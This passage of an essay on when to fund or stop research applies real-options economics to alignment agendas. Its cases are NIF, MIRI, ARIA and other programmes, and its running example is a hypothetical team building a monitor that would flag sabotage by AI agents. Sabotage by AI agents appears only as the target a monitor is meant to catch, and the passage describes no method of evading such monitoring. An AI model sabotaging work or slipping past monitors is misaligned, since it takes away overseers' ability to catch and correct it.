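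Technical uncertainty raises the critical value above the value of the finished project, because each payment also buys information about whether to make the next one. Let *V* be the value of the finished project and *s* the standard deviation of its total cost, as a fraction of the expected cost. If there is no interest to pay and no other uncertainty, Pindyck's formulas give a critical value of *V* × (1 + *s*²/(1 + *s*²)). With *s* = 0.5, the investor should continue as long as the expected remaining cost is less than 20 percent above *V*. With *s* = 1, which Pindyck thinks research programmes could easily exceed, the margin is 50 percent. The margin may be larger still if the early phases resolve most of the uncertainty, which is another reason to pay for cheap early tests.

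A team could abuse this margin by arguing that the funder should tolerate higher costs because they are so unpredictable. But the margin exists only because the funder will stop the project if the news is bad, so a funder that never stops projects should not pay more than *V*.

Uncertainty about outside costs, such as wages, materials and regulations, has the opposite effect. These costs change whether or not anyone is working on the project, so an investor can learn about them for free by waiting. Suppose a project costs $3 today, is equally likely to cost $2 or $4 next year, and produces a result worth $3.20. Investing now gains $0.20, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls gains 0.5 × (3.20 − 2) = $0.60 on average.

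Pindyck applied the rule to American nuclear plants as they stood in late 1982. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000, and the average expected cost of building it was $1,435. With technical uncertainty alone, the critical cost was between about $1,610 and $1,880, so the average plant was worth building. But regulations were changing unpredictably, and at his higher estimate of that uncertainty the critical cost fell below $900. Utilities would then have done better to stop work even on plants that were 40 percent complete.

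Some utilities cancelled partly built plants, including one that was more than 90 percent complete. If the last tenth of that plant had cost a tenth of the average total, or about $144 per kilowatt, finishing it would have been worthwhile under every assumption Pindyck tried. The cancellation makes sense under his rule only if the remaining work had become several times more expensive. Likewise, a funder can't infer the cost of the last 10 percent of a project from a team's report that it is "90 percent done."

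In alignment research, the outside costs include computing and, increasingly, the AI agents that do some of the work. If a funder expects agents to make the monitoring team's planned work much cheaper next year, the funder has a reason to wait.

Pindyck also assumes that investors can spread technical risk over many projects. Whalley (2008), in *Optimal R&D investment for a risk-averse entrepreneur*, drops this assumption. An entrepreneur with a lot at stake in one project may stop while the expected cost is still below the value of the result, at about 76 percent of that value in one of her cases. A government with dozens of grants is closer to Pindyck's investor, while a small foundation that has put most of its money into one agenda is closer to Whalley's entrepreneur.

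### Failure, deadlines and rival agendas

In Pindyck's basic model, a funder who keeps paying eventually gets a finished project of known value. He shows how to let that value fluctuate, but the project can still always be finished at some cost. Research can fail outright, so a funder should multiply the value of the result by the chance that the approach works.

If the result is needed by a certain date, the funder should also multiply by the chance of it arriving in time. A missed prerequisite then counts against an agenda twice, because it raises the remaining cost and makes the result more likely to be late.

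A deadline also weakens the case for waiting. In the $3 project example, suppose starting now would certainly produce the result in time. Waiting a year is then better only if the chance of still finishing in time is above 75 percent.

Rival agendas matter because a funder with a limited budget can't support everything that passes the test. Suppose it has £3 million and is considering two agendas that each cost that much, one with an expected value of £3.5 million and the other £5 million. Both are worth more than they cost, but only the second should get the money. Pindyck points out that his model fixes the order of spending in advance, whereas the economist Martin Weitzman studied the more general problem of which opportunities to try and in what order.

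### The decision under each reading

Suppose the monitoring team costs £1 million a year, and a monitor is worth £20 million to the funder if it arrives within six years and nothing if it arrives later. Suppose also that nobody learns whether the approach works until the team has finished, and that a funder with the right to stop does so as soon as another unplanned step makes the six-year deadline impossible. The table uses the same discovery rates and chances of success as the duration forecasts.

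| Reading of the new step | Chance of success within six years | Expected value | Average spending without the right to stop | Average spending with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition to the goal (original goal only) | 47% | £9.4m | £4.7m | £4.0m |
| Prerequisite | 16% | £3.3m | £5.9m | £2.9m |
| Prerequisite that also casts doubt on the approach | 12% | £2.3m | £5.9m | £2.9m |

**If the step is a prerequisite**, the funder should compare the remaining cost with the goal's value again, as if the project were new, because a goal that always required the step may still not be worth its new cost. Here a funder that commits to the full six years loses about £2.6 million on average, while one that can stop gains about £0.4 million. The funder should therefore offer a grant that ends at the next unplanned step unless it decides to renew.

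The gain of £0.4 million is small, and nobody can reliably put a price on a finished monitor, so it is easier to work out how much the monitor would have to be worth for the grant to break even. That value is about £18 million with the right to stop and about £36 million without it.

**If the approach may be a dead end**, the funder should turn down the request for the whole project, since it would lose about £0.5 million even with the right to stop. It could still pay for a test of whether the approach works. A reliable test with immediate results would be worth up to £1.1 million, because the funder would stop in the 57 percent of cases where the approach doesn't work and gain about £2.6 million on average in the rest. A real test would be less reliable and worth less, but the comparison of planted flaws with honest mistakes would take only a few weeks.

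If the test or a proof shows that the approach cannot work, its expected value is zero and funding for it should stop. The funder could then pay for another branch that doesn't rely on the same assumption, such as a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning. That branch needs its own estimate of cost and chance of success. The same team may be the best choice because of what it has learned, but the money it has already spent is no reason to choose it.

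**If the step serves a larger goal**, the funder should keep paying for the original project because it is still a good investment. The addition needs a new proposal with its own price and value. That price may be higher than the cost of the work. If the team develops a way to recognise sabotage before finishing the monitor it promised, the chance of delivering that monitor within six years falls from 47 to about 31 percent, which costs the funder about £3.1 million in expected value on top of the £1.5 million for the work. Doing the addition afterwards, or giving it to other people, avoids most of that loss.

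**If the team narrows its goal**, the funder should lower its valuation before it looks at the new schedule. A monitor that flags dangerous flaws without recognising sabotage might be useful, but other tools may already do part of that job. Even with the 47 percent chance in the first row of the table, the funder would break even only if the smaller monitor is worth about £8.6 million. A funder that kept the old £20 million valuation would approve the project because it had become cheaper, without noticing that it was now paying for a less capable monitor.

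### UK AISI: paying for the gaps separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds outside specialists to fill the gaps in its safety case sketches, which should limit how much depends on any one agenda. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes the plan as taking "as many shots on these subproblems as possible".

One of these gaps is how to find inputs that would make an apparently well-behaved model misbehave. According to UK AISI, defining this problem separately gives interpretability researchers a target that doesn't require reverse-engineering the whole network. Debate researchers can meanwhile assume that someone else will solve it.

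Pfau hopes that another way of supervising AI systems could replace debate and leave the same gaps. In the discussion of AISI's agenda, a reader who didn't expect debate to work was still glad that it led to problems worth solving. He considered theorems about particular debate methods the most tied to debate, so these would probably lose the most value if debate proved a dead end.

AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, is large enough to fund work on many gaps at once. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, and its funding had reached £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

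Funding work on several gaps in parallel saves time but gives up some of the benefit of being able to stop after a failure. Suppose an agenda needs two steps, each costing £1 million, taking a year and having a 50 percent chance of success. A funder that pays for the second only if the first succeeds spends £1.5 million on average. Paying for both at once costs £2 million but gives an answer after one year instead of up to two. With a near deadline, the extra £0.5 million may be well spent. It is harder to justify if one required step is much more likely to fail than the others and a cheap test could check that step first.

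### ARPA-E: changing projects while they run

Public programmes typically make a grant and then intervene very little. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's research agency, keeps more control over its projects. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, describe how its staff can abandon a project while it is under way, or cut or extend its budget or timeline.

Programme directors can also change the milestones, according to the National Academies' assessment of ARPA-E. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency reviews milestones and work plans every quarter. If a project fails to make progress, its manager can end it quickly, as Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* explains.

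A manager can handle a discovered prerequisite well by adding a milestone for it, extending the timeline, and checking within three months whether the team is making progress. But changing milestones can also hide a narrowed goal, so the agency needs to keep the original milestones alongside the revised ones.

A funder that has the right to stop projects may not use it for technical reasons. The US Advanced Technology Program (ATP), which funded research by companies, issued 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004, and 77 of these projects ended early. ATP attributed 56 percent of the early endings to business matters such as changes in company strategy, markets or ownership. It attributed only 14 percent, or about 11 projects, to a lack of technical progress, which is 1.4 percent of all awards. Perhaps the programme chose unusually sound projects, or companies with failing research found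 it easier to say that their strategy had changed.

### The Nunn-McCurdy law: finding the cause first

Under the Nunn-McCurdy provisions of American law, the defence secretary must determine the root cause when growth in a major weapons programme's unit cost reaches a critical threshold. The section of the U.S. Code that sets this duty, *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*, also creates a presumption that the programme will end, so its supporters have to make the case for continuing.

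The version in the U.S. Code (2019) requires four assessments:

- the cost of completing the programme with its current requirements;
- the cost with reasonable changes to those requirements;
- the rough cost of any reasonable alternative;
- the need to cut other programmes to pay for the increase.

These four cover most of what an alignment funder would want to know. The first is the expected cost to completion, the second allows for a narrowed goal, the third compares other approaches, and the fourth covers what rival agendas would lose. A research funder would also have to consider the chance that the approach works at all, which matters less for a weapon based on tested technology.

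If the secretary keeps the programme, the U.S. Code requires a restructuring that addresses the root cause of the cost growth. Some of the duties do not apply if the programme crossed the threshold only because the quantity ordered changed. The law treats cost growth from a changed order differently from cost growth in the original order, much as a funder should separate an addition from a prerequisite.

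A research funder could borrow the procedure without the law's paperwork. For example, it could agree with the team that any new step that raises the expected cost to completion by at least half triggers a written finding on the cause and ends funding unless the funder renews it. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, but a low one would interrupt teams over ordinary setbacks, which are common in research.

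### ARIA: cancelling a step that others may complete

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme considerably since 2025. It began with three parts: mathematical tools for proving that systems are safe, specialised AI that could use those tools, and applications in areas such as energy networks. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the specialised AI. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set an application deadline of 1 October 2025 and scheduled the work from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

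ARIA stopped the selection before choosing a team. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive soon "by default". He already thought it more likely than not that no team would win the money. But he hadn't thought of stopping the process so close to the deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it.

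The programme still needed AI that could use its tools, but ARIA expected other companies to do most of the work of building it anyway. ARIA did not conclude that building it was impossible. Pindyck makes a similar case for waiting when an outside cost may fall, and ARIA's reasoning seems sound if the models arrive in time. Relying on those companies did mean giving up some control, however, because ARIA had required the non-profit to meet strong governance and security standards. Nora Ammann, now programme director, still lists the models' reliability as an open question in her May 2026 plan.

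ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and widened their purpose. The tools had been meant mainly for controlling physical systems, but would now also check software, hardware and groups of AI agents. This enlarged the goal, but it wasn't scope creep, because ARIA made the decision openly and moved money to pay for it.

The programme's wider aim changed too. In the 2024 plan, the aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeeper" systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA had said in November 2025 that its belief in the programme's vision was unchanged, but the goal is now different from the one in the 2024 plan. A funder who mainly wanted gatekeepers should therefore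 reassess the programme's value.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned first to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because rapid AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. ARIA would let the first-round projects run to their scheduled end and consider extending a few that had done exceptionally well. Under Pindyck's rule, it would compare each project's remaining cost with its value instead of letting them all finish. But those projects were short, and a funder that ends contracts early may find it harder to attract good teams later.

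In its newer cybersecurity call, ARIA funds teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its security in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break each system. If a missing step turns up, ARIA can reconsider after weeks rather than years. Eight weeks is probably too short to judge work like ARC's search for explanations, where even a sound approach might not produce results that quickly.

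## How past verdicts turned out and what makes them err

A funder who stops paying for an agenda seldom learns whether it would have worked. Two programmes are old enough to show how verdicts on a troubled approach can turn out. The US National Ignition Facility (NIF) missed a deadline in 2012, received several pessimistic reviews, and succeeded ten years later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did technical alignment research, abandoned its main research directions after less than four years.

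### The National Ignition Facility

NIF is a $3.5 billion laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. Its 192 beams heat a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a capsule of hydrogen fuel, which drives the rest inwards. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, the first fusion reactions produce helium nuclei that heat the fuel around them, which physicists call alpha heating, and the reaction starts to sustain itself. Physicists usually define ignition as getting more energy out of the fuel than the laser put in.

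When NIF began operating in 2009, its supporters all but promised ignition, and the government set a deadline of September 2012. Simulations had predicted that the capsules would ignite, or at least show a lot of alpha heating, but they did neither. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised the views of outside experts after a meeting in May 2012. On a scale where 1 corresponds to a megajoule of fusion energy, the experiments had reached 0.1. The pressure in the fuel was a third to a half of what ignition required. The capsule also had to implode at 370 kilometres per second, but above 300 its outer material mixed with the fuel and spoiled the reaction.

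The outside experts thought ignition by the end of 2012 was "highly unlikely". They were most concerned about the simulations, which were too unreliable to show the team what to try next. Some also doubted that the laser had enough energy to compress a large enough capsule, though several were optimistic about ignition within a few years. *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (Lindl, Moses and colleagues, 2012), the team's own account of the same meeting, described the campaign as "rapidly moving forward". Both descriptions were fair, because the laser and its instruments worked extremely well, as the experts agreed, but the capsules didn't ignite.

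NIF's trouble therefore had two possible explanations in 2012. If nobody understood the implosions well enough, the team had discovered a prerequisite and could work on it. If the laser was too weak, NIF as built was a dead end, and better simulations would only have confirmed this.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which funds NIF, told Congress in December 2012 that it had no compelling evidence that the approach couldn't work, but that it was too early to say whether it would. A National Academies committee said that missing the deadline did not reduce the long-term technical prospects of this kind of fusion energy.

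Progress at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) was slow. According to Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* (2016), a shot in late 2013 produced about 14 kilojoules, roughly half of it from alpha heating. The laser had delivered about 1,800 kilojoules.

NNSA reviewed the evidence again in 2016, this time with twenty experts, and was more pessimistic. It now asked whether NIF could ever ignite in its current form, rather than when. It called ignition unlikely within one or two years and uncertain over the next five, and set a goal of finding out by 2020 whether NIF could ignite at all. In Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016), the physicist Stephen Bodner claimed vindication for his 1995 prediction that instabilities and magnetic fields would prevent the symmetrical implosions that ignition needs. He also favoured a different type of laser, and had helped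 to build two lasers of that type.

The team kept working on the obstacles. It replaced the plastic capsules with diamond ones and put less gas in the cylinder, so that less laser light scattered. It learned to even out the implosion by shifting energy between beams. It also narrowed the tube that fills the capsule from 10 micrometres to 2, because the tube disturbed the implosion.

LLNL reports that a shot in August 2021 released 1.3 megajoules, about 70 percent of the laser's energy. On 5 December 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, about 1.5 times as much. That ratio counts only the laser light that reached the target, and the facility drew roughly 300 megajoules of electricity to produce that light. By 2025, LLNL researchers were consistently getting out more than twice the laser's energy.

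The official verdicts were fairly accurate. The 2012 experts were right about the deadline. In 2016, NNSA was right about the next two years and had good reason to be unsure about the next five. The optimists of 2012 were right that NIF would achieve ignition, but they expected it too soon. Bodner had identified a real obstacle, though it did not prove permanent.

The ability to predict ignition reliably also turned out to be less necessary than it had seemed. In 2021 JASON, an independent panel that advises the government, concluded that "predictable, reproducible ignition" was unlikely for several years. In the summer of 2022, the laboratory still could not predict whether a given shot would ignite. NIF needed better simulations, but it reached ignition before anyone could predict it reliably.

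A funder who needed ignition by 2016 would still have been right to stop paying in 2012, even though the approach eventually worked.

### MIRI's 2017 research directions

In 2017, MIRI started looking for a new way to build AI that people could align. It hoped to find practical foundations that did not depend on gradient descent, which developers use to train today's systems by repeatedly adjusting a network's weights to improve its results. MIRI pursued this partly by trying to work out parts of thinking that would be easy to inspect.

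MIRI reported "steady progress" on the project in December 2019, but also disappointment at the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

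Soares stopped partly because he thought the work was going too slowly to be ready before the first AGI, so the time was better spent on something else. On that reasoning, the approach was a dead end because of its pace, though he and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the project, some moved to other experiments, and some left.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans while supporting the old ones on a smaller scale, but it found none it wanted to commit to. Malo Bourgon explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2023, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had lost confidence that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had been more receptive than they expected.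 One colleague disagreed in the same post, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best over the longer term.

By 2025, MIRI had a communications team, a governance team and only a small amount of technical alignment research. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year (MIRI 2025), compared with $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest. The organisation had survived the failure of its approach and was pursuing its broadest aim, a good long-term future, in a different way. A donor who had paid for new foundations for AI was now paying for something else, though MIRI had announced the change openly.

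The 2020 verdict is more credible than most because it came from the people who had chosen the directions. They also risked less by giving it than many researchers would, since MIRI had already received more than $6 million in support that year and did not need to run a fundraiser. A team whose salaries depend on its next progress report would find the same admission much harder.

Outsiders cannot check whether Soares was right to stop the project, because most of the 2017 work was kept private. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) describes this as its default policy for research. If the theory was sound and the execution poor, another group could not easily take over the work and do better.

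### Why the two cases give no error rate

NIF shows that an approach can miss its deadline badly, puzzle researchers for years and still work. MIRI shows that researchers sometimes declare their own work a failure without being forced to. Both cases were picked because they are well documented, so they can't show how often verdicts are wrong.

NIF may also have survived because its experiments helped the government maintain nuclear weapons without testing them, which gave Congress a reason besides fusion to keep the laser running. A laboratory with the same results and no second purpose might well have closed in 2013, and people would now think its funders had been right to call it a dead end.

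Calculating an error rate would require a list of verdicts compiled when people made them, including those on projects that everyone has since forgotten. It would also require knowing what the abandoned projects would have achieved. This is harder because when a funder wrongly stops a project, usually nothing happens to reveal the mistake, whereas a project wrongly continued eventually fails and someone can add up the cost. Most collections of examples will therefore make persistence look like a more common mistake than it is.

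### Pressure to keep going

People may find it hard to abandon an approach they chose. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment with 240 business students. Each played an executive at a company with two main divisions. Half chose which division would get $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that someone else had already chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had since done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

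Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave the chosen division about $8 million to $9 million. Bad news therefore raised spending only among students who had made the original decision. Staw called this escalating commitment.

Giving more money to a struggling division isn't necessarily a mistake, since research may be what it needs. The evidence of bias is that students with the same information made different decisions depending on who had chosen first.

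Later results are mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek found little sign of the effect in seven comparisons with 365 participants (*Escalation Bias: Does It Extend to Marketing?*, 1993). Sleesman and colleagues combined a much larger set of studies and found that personal responsibility tends to increase commitment (*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, 2012). The effect is probably real, but a funder should not assume that it applies to a particular team, partly because students dividing imaginary money are in a very different position from researchers who have spent five years on an idea.

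A team can have good reason to exaggerate its progress even if it has no psychological attachment to its approach. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, model a project that needs two successive breakthroughs. Only the researcher can see when the first has happened, so the funder has to rely on the researcher's report. The funder also can't see whether the researcher is working or using the money for something else, so a year without a breakthrough could mean the researcher was unlucky or idle.

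The best contract in their model works as follows:

1. The funder guarantees money up to a certain date, which is a soft deadline.
2. If the researcher reports the first breakthrough by then, the funder sets a fairly short final deadline for the second.
3. If the researcher has nothing to report, the project goes on probation. The funder may end it at random at any moment until the researcher reports progress.

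The short final deadline discourages lying because a researcher who falsely claims the first breakthrough has to achieve both breakthroughs in the time allowed for one. Probation gives an honest but unlucky researcher some chance to continue, without making it safe to do nothing.

Green and Taylor's projects have no dead ends or missing steps, because both breakthroughs are possible and everyone knows they are needed. Adding dead ends and missing steps makes the problem worse. Suppose the monitoring team privately decides that code contains no trace of intent. It would lose its funding if it told the funder, but describing the labelling method as a discovered prerequisite would get it another 18 months to look for a new idea or new jobs. An honest team with a solvable problem would give the funder the same explanation.

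This matters even when teams are honest. Someone who is unsure which reading is right will probably find the arguments for one more convincing if their salary depends on it. The funder can borrow the idea of the short deadline. A team that calls a step a prerequisite should also name an early result it would expect if the step were possible, and a date for that result.

### Pressure to stop too soon

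Funders who know all this may overcorrect. In his paper on uncertain costs, Pindyck cites a model by the economist Jeffrey MacKie-Mason in which investors pay for a project and managers, whose interests conflict with theirs, decide whether to continue it. MacKie-Mason found that when the two groups learn unequally about costs, they abandon too many projects.

This can happen even in a simpler case where the funder makes the decision. Suppose ten teams each ask for £1.5 million to complete a missing step. Four can complete it, and their finished projects would be worth £3 million each. The other six have reached dead ends and will produce nothing. The projects are worth only £1.2 million on average, so a funder that can't tell the good ones from the dead ends should refuse all ten. It then avoids six bad projects but loses four good ones, each of which would have brought it a net gain of £1.5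 million.

To solve this, the good teams need evidence that a team at a dead end couldn't produce. An explanation isn't enough, because the other teams would give the same one. A perfectly reliable test would let the funder keep the four good projects and gain £6 million, so it would be worth up to £600,000 per request. Real reviews are far less reliable, but many also cost far less than that.

Both pressures can operate in the same field. A team may hide a dead end for years, which may lead its funder to refuse later requests that are honest.

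### Stopping conditions written in advance

Of the common safeguards, a stopping condition has the most direct experimental support. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), another laboratory study, compared several ways of reducing commitment to a failing course of action. People put less into a losing product when they had first set a minimum target and agreed to change course if they missed it. Making failure less threatening also helped, as did judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. However, the participants could see clearly whether the product was selling, while a research team often can't tell whether it is close to a result.

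The 2012 reviewers of NIF set a condition of this kind. Crandall reports that they agreed to support the team's plan until the end of the year. If the team had not shown alpha heating and made substantial further progress by then, they wanted the programme to shift towards understanding the physics and improving the models. NNSA did reduce the emphasis on ignition and gave more time to other experiments. The team produced clear evidence of alpha heating about a year after the deadline.

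If the reviewers had made closure the penalty for missing the target, they would have ended a programme that later succeeded. A missed target should therefore usually lead to a change in the work or a fresh review, not automatically end funding. This leaves room for excuses, but it makes an arbitrary deadline much less likely to end a programme that would have succeeded.

*A Roadmap for Inertial Fusion Energy*, from the National Academies, ties decisions to events instead of dates. Each type of fusion has to reach certain milestones before its development can continue. This suits research whose speed nobody can predict, but unless the funder also limits the money, work on an approach that never quite reaches its milestone could go on forever. Feyerabend's objection about waiting a little longer applies in that case too.

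Exploratory work suffers most from stopping conditions like these. An early-stage team may not know what a good result would look like, and if it has to name one anyway, it will tend to pick something easy. A funder could instead set a modest budget, ask only for an account of what the team learned, and save stopping conditions for the larger grant that follows.

### Dated baselines

Old predictions are useful only if people keep the categories they used to make them. MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* gives an example. In 2016, MIRI's researchers had expected significant progress on value learning and error tolerance, and little on Vingean reflection, which concerns how an AI system can trust a successor smarter than itself. Instead, they made little progress on the first two and significant progress on the third. By 2018, they had grouped most of this work under a single heading,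 and the combined forecast looked accurate because too much optimism about some topics cancelled out too much pessimism about another. MIRI warned readers that the forecast had not been accurate.

A funder who saw only the new heading would not have learned about the mistakes. Researchers often find better ways to divide a subject as they understand it more, and nobody regrouped the topics to hide anything.

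No one seems to have tested baselines on their own in a research funding experiment. They take little work, though, because the team only has to save a document and occasionally compare it with the current plan. The main danger for exploratory work is that funders treat every departure from the baseline as a failure. A team that is afraid to change its plan may carry on with a question it no longer believes in. It is better to let the team change the plan freely, as long as it dates each version and gives a reason.

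### Outside reviewers

Staw's result suggests that the person who chose an approach should not be the only one to judge it. NIF shows that appointing outsiders is not enough. GAO criticised the laboratory in 2010 for waiting four years to set up a standing committee of outside experts. The committee reported to the laboratory's director rather than to NNSA, and mainly reviewed work after it was done. GAO doubted that the committee's members could be fully candid.

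The 2012 reviewers were more independent, and their forecast for that year was correct. They were much less certain whether NIF would ever ignite, and they disagreed with one another. Outside experts are probably better at judging whether a team will meet a near deadline than whether an approach will never work. They may also have their own commitments. Bodner, for example, was independent of NIF but had spent years on a rival technology.

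Review takes time from the people doing the work, and it favours research that outsiders can easily follow. A committee reviewing MIRI's 2017 directions would have needed access to private research and enough time to learn an unfamiliar theory. It might have rejected the directions in the first year just because they were strange. For an unusual agenda, a funder could choose at least one reviewer who finds the central idea plausible and one who doesn't, and ask each to write separately. Crandall's reviewers did write separately, so the summary recorded their disagreement about the laser's energy.

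### Asking critics what would change their minds

When a critic says in advance what result would convince them, as Matolcsi did for ARC, both sides have something to check. Little evidence exists on whether this improves funding decisions. Asking a critic to do this takes little effort, but the critic can set an impossible standard, and a team may spend years meeting one that has little to do with its goal.

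The result should also be one that could arrive soon. Bodner's 1995 prediction was clear enough that the December 2022 shot counted against it, but that shot came 27 years later. Asking him about alpha heating would have been more useful, because it was a necessary step towards ignition and the team could look for it years earlier. If he had said beforehand how much alpha heating would surprise him, NNSA could have used the late 2013 shot to help assess his objection before the 2016 review.
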